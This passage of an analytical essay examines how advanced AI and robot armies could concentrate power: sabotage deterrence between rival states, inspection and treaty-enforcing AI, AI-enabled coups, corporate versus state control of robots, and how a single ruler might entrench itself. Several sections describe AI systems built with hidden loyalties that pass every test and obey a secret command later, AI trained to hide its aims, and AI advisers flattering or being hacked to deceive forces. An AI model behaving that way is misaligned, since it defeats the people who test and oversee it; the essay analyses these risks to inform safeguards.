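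Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. They also cite forecasts that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which would leave rivals time to notice. But a vague rule about AI would produce many more false alarms than one about attacks on power grids, because companies release better AI models every few weeks in the normal course of business.

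Critics also argue that sabotage may only cause delay. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, rebuild data centres or move work elsewhere. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, players often have the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, and both projects usually continue more slowly.

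Sabotage that only delays a project can still preserve a balance between rivals. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work, and a rival destroys three months' progress every four months. The project then takes 36 months. If each attack destroys four months' progress, the project never finishes. If the rival is only seven months behind, a single attack that sets the leader back seven months puts them level. But these examples assume that the rival can keep getting in, and a developer would have strong reasons to protect its saved copies after the first attack.

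The most dangerous possibility is that sabotage leads to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy paper allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response, and its threat of sabotage would then not be credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. In an earlier critique, he and two colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, warn of a hair-trigger balance in which each side studies the other's research with near-paranoid attention.

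Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Agreed steps and regular talks would make sabotage less likely to escalate into war than if each side improvised. They're right that states don't need a doctrine to attack data centres, but they play down the risk that a state would use sabotage to overtake a rival that threatens nobody. If victims can't identify the attacker, MAIM is easier to carry out but also more tempting to abuse in this way.

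Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Peace held in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to remain able to gain by striking first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect and disperse its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise call for a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, without limits on the pace of research.

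These plans conflict with MAIM. A state that buries its data centres to survive an attack also removes its rival's means of stopping it. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side could disarm the other. Resilience is safer if he is right, but if one country could use automated research to pull far ahead within months, resilience would protect that country while it did so.

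MAIM would also be much less useful once an owner had built a robot army. Wrecking a training run doesn't disable robots that are already working, and attacking thousands of armed machines would mean an ordinary war. Rivals would have to act while the factories were still under construction, when they would be least sure of the factories' purpose.

### How inspection could make restraint worthwhile

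Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, meaning that each side would rather hold back than race, but will race if it expects the other to. In Katzke and Futerman's account, even the winner of a race risks war, loss of control over its AI and the collapse of its own democracy. The payoffs to one side might look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
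| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Here a country does better by holding back as long as it thinks its rival is less than one-third likely to race. If it is certain that its rival will keep an agreement, it has no reason to cheat.

Racing alone would be worth more to an owner who wants to rule alone. If it were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Inspection could still make an agreement hold. Suppose that when inspectors catch a cheat in time, both sides start to race and get 2 each. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating is worth 2d + 5(1 − d), which is less than the 4 from keeping the agreement whenever d is above one third.

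Inspectors have to be better at catching cheats when the prize is bigger. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 20 per cent chance of catching a cheat each month.

| Value of winning alone | Chance of detection needed | Months the inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 2 |
| 10 | 75% | 7 |
| 20 | 89% | 10 |
| 50 | 96% | 15 |

An agreement about something that takes years to build can work with mediocre inspection, but one about software that a cheat could finish in a month needs almost perfect inspection. MIRI therefore wants the red line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres. This would give inspectors more time but would also delay useful AI.

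Inspectors could start with the few factories that make advanced chips, count the chips they produce and then check where those chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja support location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. An AI inspector might be able to examine a rival's secret code, report only whether it broke the rules, and then be erased, whereas human inspectors would remember what they had seen. However, a list of factories made for inspection would also show a rival where to attack.

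Katzke and Futerman think verification has worked best for weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and that the economy doesn't depend on. They believe a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. MIRI's point about ordinary software products suggests that it might not, and robots would clearly meet neither. A treaty could limit missiles, explosives and armoured machines, but it could hardly ban delivery robots that a software update might turn into soldiers. Inspectors would need regular access to the software as well as the factories.

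### A treaty that machines enforce

Inspection shows that somebody has broken a treaty, but it doesn't stop them. This is a serious problem when a rising owner will soon be strong enough to ignore the other side's protests. One possible solution is for both sides to build an AI together, with enough power of its own that neither side would gain by breaking the treaty.

The enforcer might not have to be very strong. In the earlier example of a preventive war, one owner's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, and peace was possible if something kept it below 0.6. Suppose the rising owner will have seven units of force and its rival three, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total force. If a joint AI with 1.7 units fought whoever broke the treaty, the rising owner's chance of winning a war it started would fall to just under 0.6. The rival would no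 longer need to attack early, and the enforcer would oppose it if it did.

The enforcer's force would have to grow with those of the owners. If both owners doubled their forces and the enforcer's stayed the same size, the rising owner's chance would go back up to about 0.65. The treaty could avoid this by giving the enforcer a fixed share of all new robots. Or the enforcer could control something both owners needed, such as a licence without which their chips would stop working.

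Two owners might trust such a machine more than a human peacekeeper. They could both inspect its training and test copies of it in thousands of simulated crises, and nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not built a secret loyalty into it. Testing might not reveal one, since an AI could behave well in every test and obey a hidden command later. The two sides would probably have to choose the training data together, watch all of the training and run the finished system on hardware that both had checked.

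Rivals that set up a treaty enforcer would also have to decide who could switch it off. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss joint off-switches for AI projects. For a risky project, each side should be able to stop the work alone. But neither side should be able to stop a treaty enforcer alone, because a side planning to cheat would do so first. The two sides together should still be able to correct or replace it, or an error in its design could become permanent.

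The treaty would have to be clear enough for a machine to apply. A ban on "preparations for war" would leave the enforcer to decide what a new robot factory was for, and a mistake could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent. Limits on the number and location of robots would be safer, though owners would look for ways round them. If the parties tried to stop this by making the enforcer stronger than all of them combined, they would create a single sovereign themselves. An enforcer just strong enough to tip the balance between them would be less dangerous, but it could not protect other people if the owners agreed to break the treaty at those people's expense.

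Pimpale doubts that a leader would accept such limits, since only the country behind would gain from them. That is true if the leader can finish its project without interference. But he also expects the weaker side to consider sabotage, attacks on supply chains and even strikes on data centres, and a leader might give up some of its advantage to avoid those. Agreement would be easiest while neither side knew who would win. Once one side was clearly ahead, it would have less reason to sign, and its rival could not wait as long before acting.

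The major nuclear powers could promise that a human being will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but even this much simpler rule has been hard for governments to make precise. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have not agreed on what it would mean and have held no sustained talks on how each would apply or enforce it. The association wants them to start with a formal commitment. That would be far easier than inspecting robot software or building a joint AI, because none of them would have to give up any weapons.

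## Whether companies, governments or commanders would control the robots

A treaty limiting robots would be of little use if the governments that signed it didn't command the robots in their own countries. Companies will probably build most of the robots, and businesses, police forces and armies will use them. Any of these could end up with real control, depending on whose orders the robots follow.

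### Who can give a robot orders

Suppose a delivery company buys 10,000 robots. They belong to it by law, but at least four parties might be able to direct them.

| Party | How it could direct the robots | How it could lose control |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery company | Daily instructions | The maker cancels its account, or the state seizes the robots |
| The maker | A software update that changes what the robots do or whom they obey | The delivery company blocks updates, or the maker's engineers refuse to write one |
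| The state | A law, a court order or a raid | The robots resist, or officials don't enforce the order |
| An intruder | Stolen passwords or a flaw in the software | The maker repairs the flaw |

When everyone who can give robots orders wants the same thing, it is hard to tell who is in command. If a delivery company told its robots to keep working and their maker sent an update telling them to stop, the company might find that it had controlled them only while the maker agreed.

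Simpler machines already raise this problem. In 2022 Russian troops took tractors and harvesters from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of the machines were taken to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw let an attacker take full control of one robot, which could then infect others nearby.

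Stopping a machine is easier than directing it. Whoever locked the tractors couldn't drive them back remotely. But a veto can matter a lot in war. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use it to attack the Russian fleet. Ukraine had the weapons and its officers gave the orders, but the attack depended on a service that a private citizen in another country could withhold.

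The state's powers are broader than the robot maker's but slower to use. Police can raid the maker's offices and force engineers to hand over the signing keys, the secret codes that prove an update is genuine. But a raid takes hours, and an update might reach every robot within minutes, so a maker that moved first might use the robots to keep the police out. For now, the maker would need human engineers to write and approve that update, and any of them could refuse or warn someone. If AI did that work, the head of the company might not need anyone else's cooperation.

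### Three ways to make a coup easier

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could enable a coup even in an established democracy, and that one person might be able to carry it out. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they identify three things that would help the plotters.

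One possibility is that the robots obey a single leader. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the designers might train them to follow both the president and the law without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually into military robots that would pass every test but obey him when he gave the order.

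Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy. They could use it to hack the army's robots or secretly build a force of their own. Building a force today takes so many people and so much time that others would notice, but fewer people would see what an automated factory was making.

A commander has one advantage over a company head because the state already gives him weapons and a reason to use them. In one of the paper's scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. But a commander who seized power would still depend on whoever supplied software and spare parts for his robots, unless he also seized the manufacturer.

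A plotter wouldn't need the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stood aside, and that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. This argument may be weaker for a robot army. Human soldiers often stand aside because they don't know which side will win or don't want to shoot their comrades. Neither reason would apply to robots that were reliably loyal to the constitution, so a plotter with a tenth of the machines might have to fight the rest.

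All three risks require AI far more capable than any that existed when the paper came out, and the first two also require governments or armies to use it widely. The evidence is thinnest for hidden loyalties. Researchers have trained AI systems to hide their aims, but Davidson and his colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to detect.

### Whether a company could defeat its own government

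*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives the most explicit estimate of who would end up in control. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The author is pseudonymous and is connected to Forethought's newsletter by a linkpost.

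Most of that risk involves heads of government. In the two routes the author considers most likely, either an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes in which company leaders take power without such a partner add up to about 8 per cent. The author thinks these are less likely because governments can notice when a domestic company is growing dangerously strong and step in.

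These figures are largely one person's judgement. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. Small changes to the inputs of such a model can greatly change the result. For example, raising the chance of each step in a five-step route from 50 to 70 per cent raises the chance of the whole route from 3 to 17 per cent.

The 23 per cent is also conditional on superintelligence arriving and researchers solving alignment. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 60 per cent chance of arriving this century, and that researchers then had a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment, would put the overall chance of this outcome at about 7 per cent. A group of 24 people might be a stable oligarchy, so the figure doesn't measure the chance of a single sovereign.

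Governments seem more likely than companies to control the robots because they start with armies, courts and far more money. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP, while the largest country's share is about a quarter. A government could cut off a company's electricity or arrest its head long before the company had an army.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how this could change. If faster AI research turned one company's lead of a few months into an enormous one, the police and the army might need that company's AI to protect them from the same AI. If that AI were loyal to the company, Cotra writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

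A reader named Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what the AI's goals should be. Nationalisation would protect the state from the company, but it would not protect the public from a government that controlled the AI. Cotra's scenario requires the government to see a company become dangerous and not act until it is too late, which could happen if the government already relied on the company's AI for advice.

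*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which nobody wins. By 2029 robotics companies have private fleets that mine and manufacture everything they need to make more robots. Governments feel threatened, but their legislatures can't agree on what to do. Authoritarian states nationalise their robotics industries, while companies elsewhere ask for permission to defend themselves. Employees of these companies come to see their employer as their protector, and those who disagree leave.

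Then foreign spy drones enter one company's site. The company destroys them and attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. Its own government sends in the police, so the company secretly launches a cyberattack on that government to distract it. The government finds out and responds with military force, which alarms robotics companies everywhere and starts several civil wars. One company releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its own staff, to bargain with. The bargaining fails and most people die.

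Critch and Tsimerman offer this scenario as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Its dates look much too early, since it has humanoid robots able to do almost any job by 2027. The conflict is believable, because neither side starts out wanting a war and each has grounds to fear the other. The scenario also complicates the argument that owners would fight one another, because its companies still compete but sympathise with each other over a common enemy. Owners might therefore turn on their rivals only after the state had stopped being a threat.

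Companies might control the robots without fighting the state. In a scenario that Rose Hadshar discusses with 80,000 Hours, candidates win elections by promising people material benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. The elected government would still formally command the robots, but the oligarchs would decide its orders.

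### The East India Company's army

A company has held the powers of a state before. In a Bloomberg column, published in Bulgarian by Investor.bg as *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, Gautam Mukunda compares AI companies to the British East India Company. Founded in 1600, the company minted coins, ran courts and collected taxes. Its army reached about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and swore loyalty to the company instead of the Crown. The company gained the right to tax Bengal in 1765 and raised those taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people.

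The company never tried to conquer Britain. Its army was half a world away, and its directors and shareholders lived in London, where the government could arrest them. It could protect itself more easily through the House of Commons, where almost a quarter of members owned its shares or took its money in the 1770s.

Even so, Parliament gradually took control. The company needed a loan in 1772, and Parliament attached conditions. A law of 1784 gave ministers the power to supervise its political affairs, and later charters ended its trading monopolies. Britain took over its territory and army after the Indian uprising of 1857. A state can therefore gain control of a company that has a larger army if the company depends on the state for money and legal privileges, but in this case it took most of a century.

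The uprising that finally destroyed the East India Company started among its own Indian soldiers. Robots wouldn't mutiny over their treatment, so a company with a robot army wouldn't face that danger. A robot army might also be easier to seize than a human one. When the Crown absorbed the East India Company's European troops, many protested and thousands took their discharge. To take over robots, a new owner would only need to change their passwords, if the old owner could be made to hand over the existing ones.

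### How Putin subdued the oligarchs

In the 1990s a few Russian businessmen acquired oil companies, mines and television channels cheaply, and in 1996 they helped Boris Yeltsin win re-election. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and acted against those who used their wealth politically. Within about a year, Vladimir Gusinsky and Boris Berezovsky had left the country and lost control of their television channels. In 2003 security agents arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man. He spent ten years in prison, and the state oil company Rosneft acquired the main production business of his company, Yukos. Most of the other oligarchs kept their fortunes and stayed out of opposition politics.

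In *Dictators and Oligarchs* (2009), the economists Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin model how oligarchs choose between a strong ruler and a weak one when courts can't protect property. A strong ruler can stop oligarchs from raiding one another's businesses, but he can also take any one oligarch's property. A weak ruler is less able to take their property but doesn't stop the raiding.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each oligarch could earn 10 a year, but under a weak ruler spends 3 of it on bribes and lawyers to fight the others. If he values each year at 0.9 of the one before, keeping 7 a year is worth 70 to him. Under a strong ruler he keeps all 10, but each year he risks losing everything. He prefers the strong ruler if that annual risk is below about 5 per cent, the level at which both options are worth 70.

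A strong ruler can also ruin the oligarchs one at a time. Suppose ten of them could remove him by acting together, but each would lose a fifth of their fortune. After he ruins the first, each of the remaining nine has an 11 per cent chance of being next. If they think only about the next victim, they will not resist, because their expected loss from waiting is smaller than a fifth of their fortune. Once only four are left, each faces a 25 per cent risk and will resist, but four may be too few to remove him. If they expected him to continue, they would resist at the start, so he benefits from convincing them that he will ruin only those who challenge him.

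This suggests that robot owners might accept a ruler to protect them from one another, and then be unable to control him. But Russia's oligarchs had bodyguards rather than armies, so they could do little when armed agents came to arrest them. An owner whose factories could produce thousands of armed drones before the police arrived would be in a much stronger position.

Even a private army may not be enough to defy a state. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, sent his men towards Moscow. He called off the march within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. Wagner relied on the Russian state for money and ammunition, so it was much less independent than a self-sufficient robot force would be.

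### Musk's influence over Tesla's robots

Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. On a call with investors in October 2025, Musk said he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" if shareholders could later remove him. He said he wanted a strong influence over it, though not control. By "army" he probably meant a very large number of robot workers, but he was still concerned that he could build them and then lose the power to direct them.

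In 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a pay plan for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Jacobs (2025), in *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk*, reports that about 75 per cent of voting shares supported the plan, and that it could raise his stake from about 13 to 25 per cent. To receive the full amount, he must meet targets that include deploying a million Optimus robots. TRT World's *Elon Musk secures record $1 trillion pay deal* describes this target as selling the robots. At the shareholder meeting, Musk suggested that Optimus could work in healthcare, manufacturing and law enforcement.

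A quarter of the votes would give Musk more influence than it might seem, because many other shareholders don't vote. If the holders of 60 per cent of the other shares vote, he needs about 38 per cent of their votes to win with a 13 per cent stake, but only 22 per cent with a 25 per cent stake. Inquisitr's *Elon Musk drops a bombshell at Tesla* reports that two firms that advise shareholders opposed the plan, warning that his stake could approach 30 per cent and make it much harder for the board to resist him. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also voted against it, partly because Tesla depended so much on one person.

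His influence may have grown since. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, reports that in September 2026 the US financial regulator cleared a programme that automatically votes small investors' shares as the board recommends. Tesla had delayed its annual meeting, and shareholders might also have to vote on a merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

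The form of a merger could matter more than the pay plan. Legal 500's *Corporate Control, Executive Incentives, And Board Oversight* (2026) explains that some companies issue shares with extra votes, which can give a founder a much larger share of the votes than of the company's value. Someone with 10 per cent of the shares would have 53 per cent of the votes if each of his shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one.

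None of this gives Musk an army, and Inquisitr also reports that no Optimus robot was yet doing useful daily work in Tesla's factories. Shareholders choose the board, and the board chooses who runs the company, but their votes matter only if the robots follow the new boss's commands. If Musk could program the robots to obey him personally, he wouldn't need a quarter of the shares. His wish for more votes suggests that he expects the law to determine who runs Tesla.

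### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic fell out in 2026 over who decides how the military uses AI. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the department would not let a private supplier dictate its operations.

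According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept new terms, and the company refused on 26 February. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic and declared it a supply-chain risk. In March, his department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

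Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes that she left the government free to choose its supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate decision to exclude Claude. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the department can keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

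The courts also looked at how much control a maker keeps after it delivers an AI system. The government claimed that Anthropic might have a back door into models in national security systems, but MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin found it had none. Anthropic acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the appeals court majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company might use such restrictions to block work the contract allowed.

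Anthropic could shape Claude's behaviour before handing it over, but it couldn't give it orders on a battlefield. Although the government could replace Claude, doing so didn't give it a version without the restrictions. Hegseth had also proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in the name of national defence. If the government could do that whenever it liked, a maker's restrictions would last only as long as the government tolerated them.

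The dispute supports the view that a government is usually stronger than a company in its own country, but the courts limited how the government could use that strength. The dispute also concerned software that the government could replace. If only one company could make an army's robots work, the government would find it much harder to stop working with that company.

### Safeguards inside a state

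Davidson and his colleagues recommend that AI systems follow the law even when a leader tells them not to. Robots that did this would refuse to shut down a parliament, whoever gave the order. But in a constitutional crisis, a president and a court often disagree about what the law is. A ruler who controls the courts can also act through them. Russian courts approved Khodorkovsky's imprisonment and the seizure of his company's assets, so robots that obeyed court orders would have carried out both.

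Another safeguard is to require several people to approve important orders. Suppose three officials decide independently, and each would approve 10 per cent of unlawful orders and 95 per cent of lawful ones.

| Rule | Chance that an unlawful order passes | Chance that a lawful order passes |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 95% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 99.3% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 86% |

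Requiring two out of three is better than relying on one official in both respects. Requiring all three would protect even better against a coup, but it would block one lawful order in seven, which an army under attack might not accept.

The calculation assumes that a leader can't replace people who refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. His attorney general and deputy attorney general both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order. If each official has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, a leader who can keep replacing them will have to ask ten on average to find one who agrees. Forethought suggests giving judges a veto, which would help if the leader couldn't dismiss the judges.

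Governments could also buy military AI from several independent companies, so that no single maker could secretly control the whole force. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that any given supplier has built a hidden loyalty into its robots. With one supplier, there is a 10 per cent chance that every robot has a hidden loyalty. With three suppliers each providing a third of the robots, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but there is a 27 per cent chance that at least a third of the robots have hidden loyalties. Using three suppliers is an improvement only if the robots without hidden loyalties can defeat the others, which is less certain if a few battalions can sometimes take over a country.

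Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to ignore one supplier's objections. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's terms by removing Claude. Davidson and colleagues hope that contracts could stop officials from misusing AI, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. Such limits would be more effective if every supplier imposed the same ones or the legislature made them law.

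Outside experts looking for hidden loyalties would need to examine a model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. They would have to start well before the army bought anything, because a compromised AI might already have helped to build the model they were testing. An auditor with that much access could steal the model or tamper with it, so someone would have to monitor the auditors too.

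Cotra proposes a different check, which would require companies to sell outsiders any AI model they use internally, so that a company's head couldn't keep the best AI for himself. Selling a model would be dangerous if it could design weapons or break into power grids. Davidson and his colleagues would use such a model to strengthen important computer systems before its wider release, with several people watching how it was used.

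A leader could remove many of these safeguards before taking power. Davidson and his colleagues think the safeguards would still help, because the leader would need other people's consent to remove some of them, and because some leaders would seize power only if it were easy. War would make safeguards harder to keep. If a rival were deploying a million robots, officials who insisted on three approvals and a long audit would struggle to convince anyone that a coup was the greater danger.

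## Whether a single ruler would last, and how it would treat everyone else

An owner who had defeated or outgrown every rival would still have to keep power, and how long it did so would matter to everyone else. A ruler who expects to lose power soon has little reason to look after the country, while a ruler nobody can remove could make mistakes permanent.

The economist Bryan Caplan points out in *What the Future Holds* that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao's. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or whether these were just unlucky. If they were unlucky, later rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

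### What has ended past autocracies

Insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's count, and popular revolts removed far fewer. Obedient machines would reduce both dangers, though the ruler would still have to worry about anyone who could change the machines' orders.

Foreign armies ended the rule of Hitler and Saddam Hussein. Obedient machines don't remove this danger for a national ruler, because the enemy may have them too, but a world ruler would have no foreign enemies.

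Dictators also make mistakes because people are afraid to tell them the truth. On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that Romanians supported him. The crowd booed, he fled the next day, and a firing squad shot him on Christmas Day. AI surveillance might have warned him. Carvalho cites evidence that China exports such technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. But AI trained to please a ruler could produce flattering reports, as courtiers do. A world ruler would also have no foreign countries to compare with his own, which would make it harder for him to see that his policies were failing.

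Caplan thinks succession is the key to a long-lived regime, and that it puts totalitarian states in a dilemma. They fall behind if they cut themselves off from freer countries, but if they stay open, their future leaders see how other people live and may stop believing in the system. A world government would avoid this dilemma because there would be no freer countries. He therefore sees movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession as the main technological one.

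Obedient machines don't solve the problem of succession by themselves, since their owner still dies. Medicine might postpone it. Carvalho suggests that a small elite could keep the benefits of ageing research to itself, and a regime whose rulers lived for 300 years would face far fewer successions.

### Rule by a machine that keeps the ruler's goals

AI might also make a successor unnecessary. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI could make some features of the world, such as the values its institutions serve, almost impossible to change. Goals usually shift when one person inherits power from another. A computer could store a detailed description of the first ruler's goals and copy it without loss. AI systems that shared those goals could then run the government, apply the goals to new situations and check one another for signs that their goals had changed.

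Finnveden and his colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if its designers knew how to give AI systems the goals they intended, most of the world's economic and military power backed it at the start, and it was strong enough to defeat outside threats. A single sovereign would already meet the last two conditions. These claims are about what would be technically possible, and a ruler might not want such an institution.

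Keeping several copies of the goals would protect them well against random damage. If each of three copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks, two or more would be corrupted only 0.03 per cent of the time. But all three would contain any mistake the designers made when they wrote the goals down.

Very long rule requires an extremely low risk of failure. The table assumes that the risk stays the same every year.

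| Yearly risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a single ruler would need a yearly risk of losing power below about one in 1.4 million. No institution has existed long enough to show that this is possible.

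### Heirs, faulty machines and distant territory

A ruler who names a human heir gives that person a reason to want him dead, but if he names nobody, he risks a fight over the succession when he dies. Robot guards could protect him from an impatient heir, but they would need a way to detect when control should pass to someone else. Anyone who could get them to accept a false report of the ruler's death could take over everything at once.

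Even peaceful successions add up to a large risk. If each ruler reigned for 25 years, a thousand years would require 40 successions. If each succession had a 95 per cent chance of passing power to someone who kept the system going, the chance of all 40 doing so would be 13 per cent. At 99 per cent, it would be 67 per cent.

An AI heir would avoid family quarrels, but the ruler would have to decide how much its goals could change. To make his wishes fully permanent, he would have to give up the power to correct the AI if he changed his mind. If he kept that power, a thief or usurper might use it.

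The machines' loyalties might also drift. If each generation of AI designs the next, an error or a hidden loyalty can pass to later generations. A single ruler could reduce this risk by no longer building better machines, which competing owners could not do without falling behind. But hackers would then have decades to study the same machines.

Distance could eventually split a realm that spread to other stars, though it would hardly affect one confined to Earth, where orders arrive almost instantly. A message to the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive, and the reply would take as long to return. Machines there would have to act without instructions, and might obey an old order or recognise a different heir. Giving every machine the same fixed goals would help, but small differences in how they interpreted those goals could grow over centuries.

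On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, and describes the estimate as very uncertain. Both figures are educated guesses. Caplan's would come to about half a per cent per century if the risk were spread evenly, but AI could concentrate much of it in the next few decades.

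### Why a secure ruler might take less

If such a ruler did last, its subjects might be better off than under one who feared losing power. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that people fare worst under "roving bandits", who steal everything and move on. Each bandit takes all he can because another would take whatever he left, so nobody has a reason to produce much. A "stationary bandit" who controls all the theft in one place gains more by taxing people and leaving them enough to keep working. His stake in what they produce, which Olson calls an encompassing interest, also gives him a reason to keep order and pay for other public goods that make people more productive.

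Whether a ruler gains by seizing property depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a farm is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last 10 years would collect only 50 in tax, so he gains by seizing the farm, while one who expects to last 40 years would collect 200, so he leaves it alone. Obedient machines could make a ruler more secure and therefore less likely to seize property.

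Even a secure autocrat takes a lot in tax. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a majority earning its living in the market takes less tax for itself than an autocrat would, because high taxes also reduce its own earnings. The table shows a simplified example in which output is 100 without tax and falls in proportion to the tax rate, and the rulers keep all the tax.

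| Rulers' share of market income | Tax rate they choose | Total output | Income left after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| A quarter | 33% | 67 | 44 |
| 40 per cent | 17% | 83 | 69 |
| Half | 0% | 100 | 100 |

A ruler whose own income came entirely from robots outside the taxed economy would be in the first row. If people worked less, he would lose tax revenue but no other income.

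Tyler Cowen, another economist, doubts that real rulers behave like this. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objects that Olson's argument treats the ruler much like a profit-maximising business, and cites Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who did not act like one. Caplan supports this objection in his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), where he writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians and needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. He says its main purpose was to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

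A ruler with robots would already have obedient servants, so he might have less reason to remake people by force. But if he wanted everyone to share his beliefs, he would lose little by imprisoning or killing those who refused, because he would not need their work.

### Thompson's model of a powerful AI

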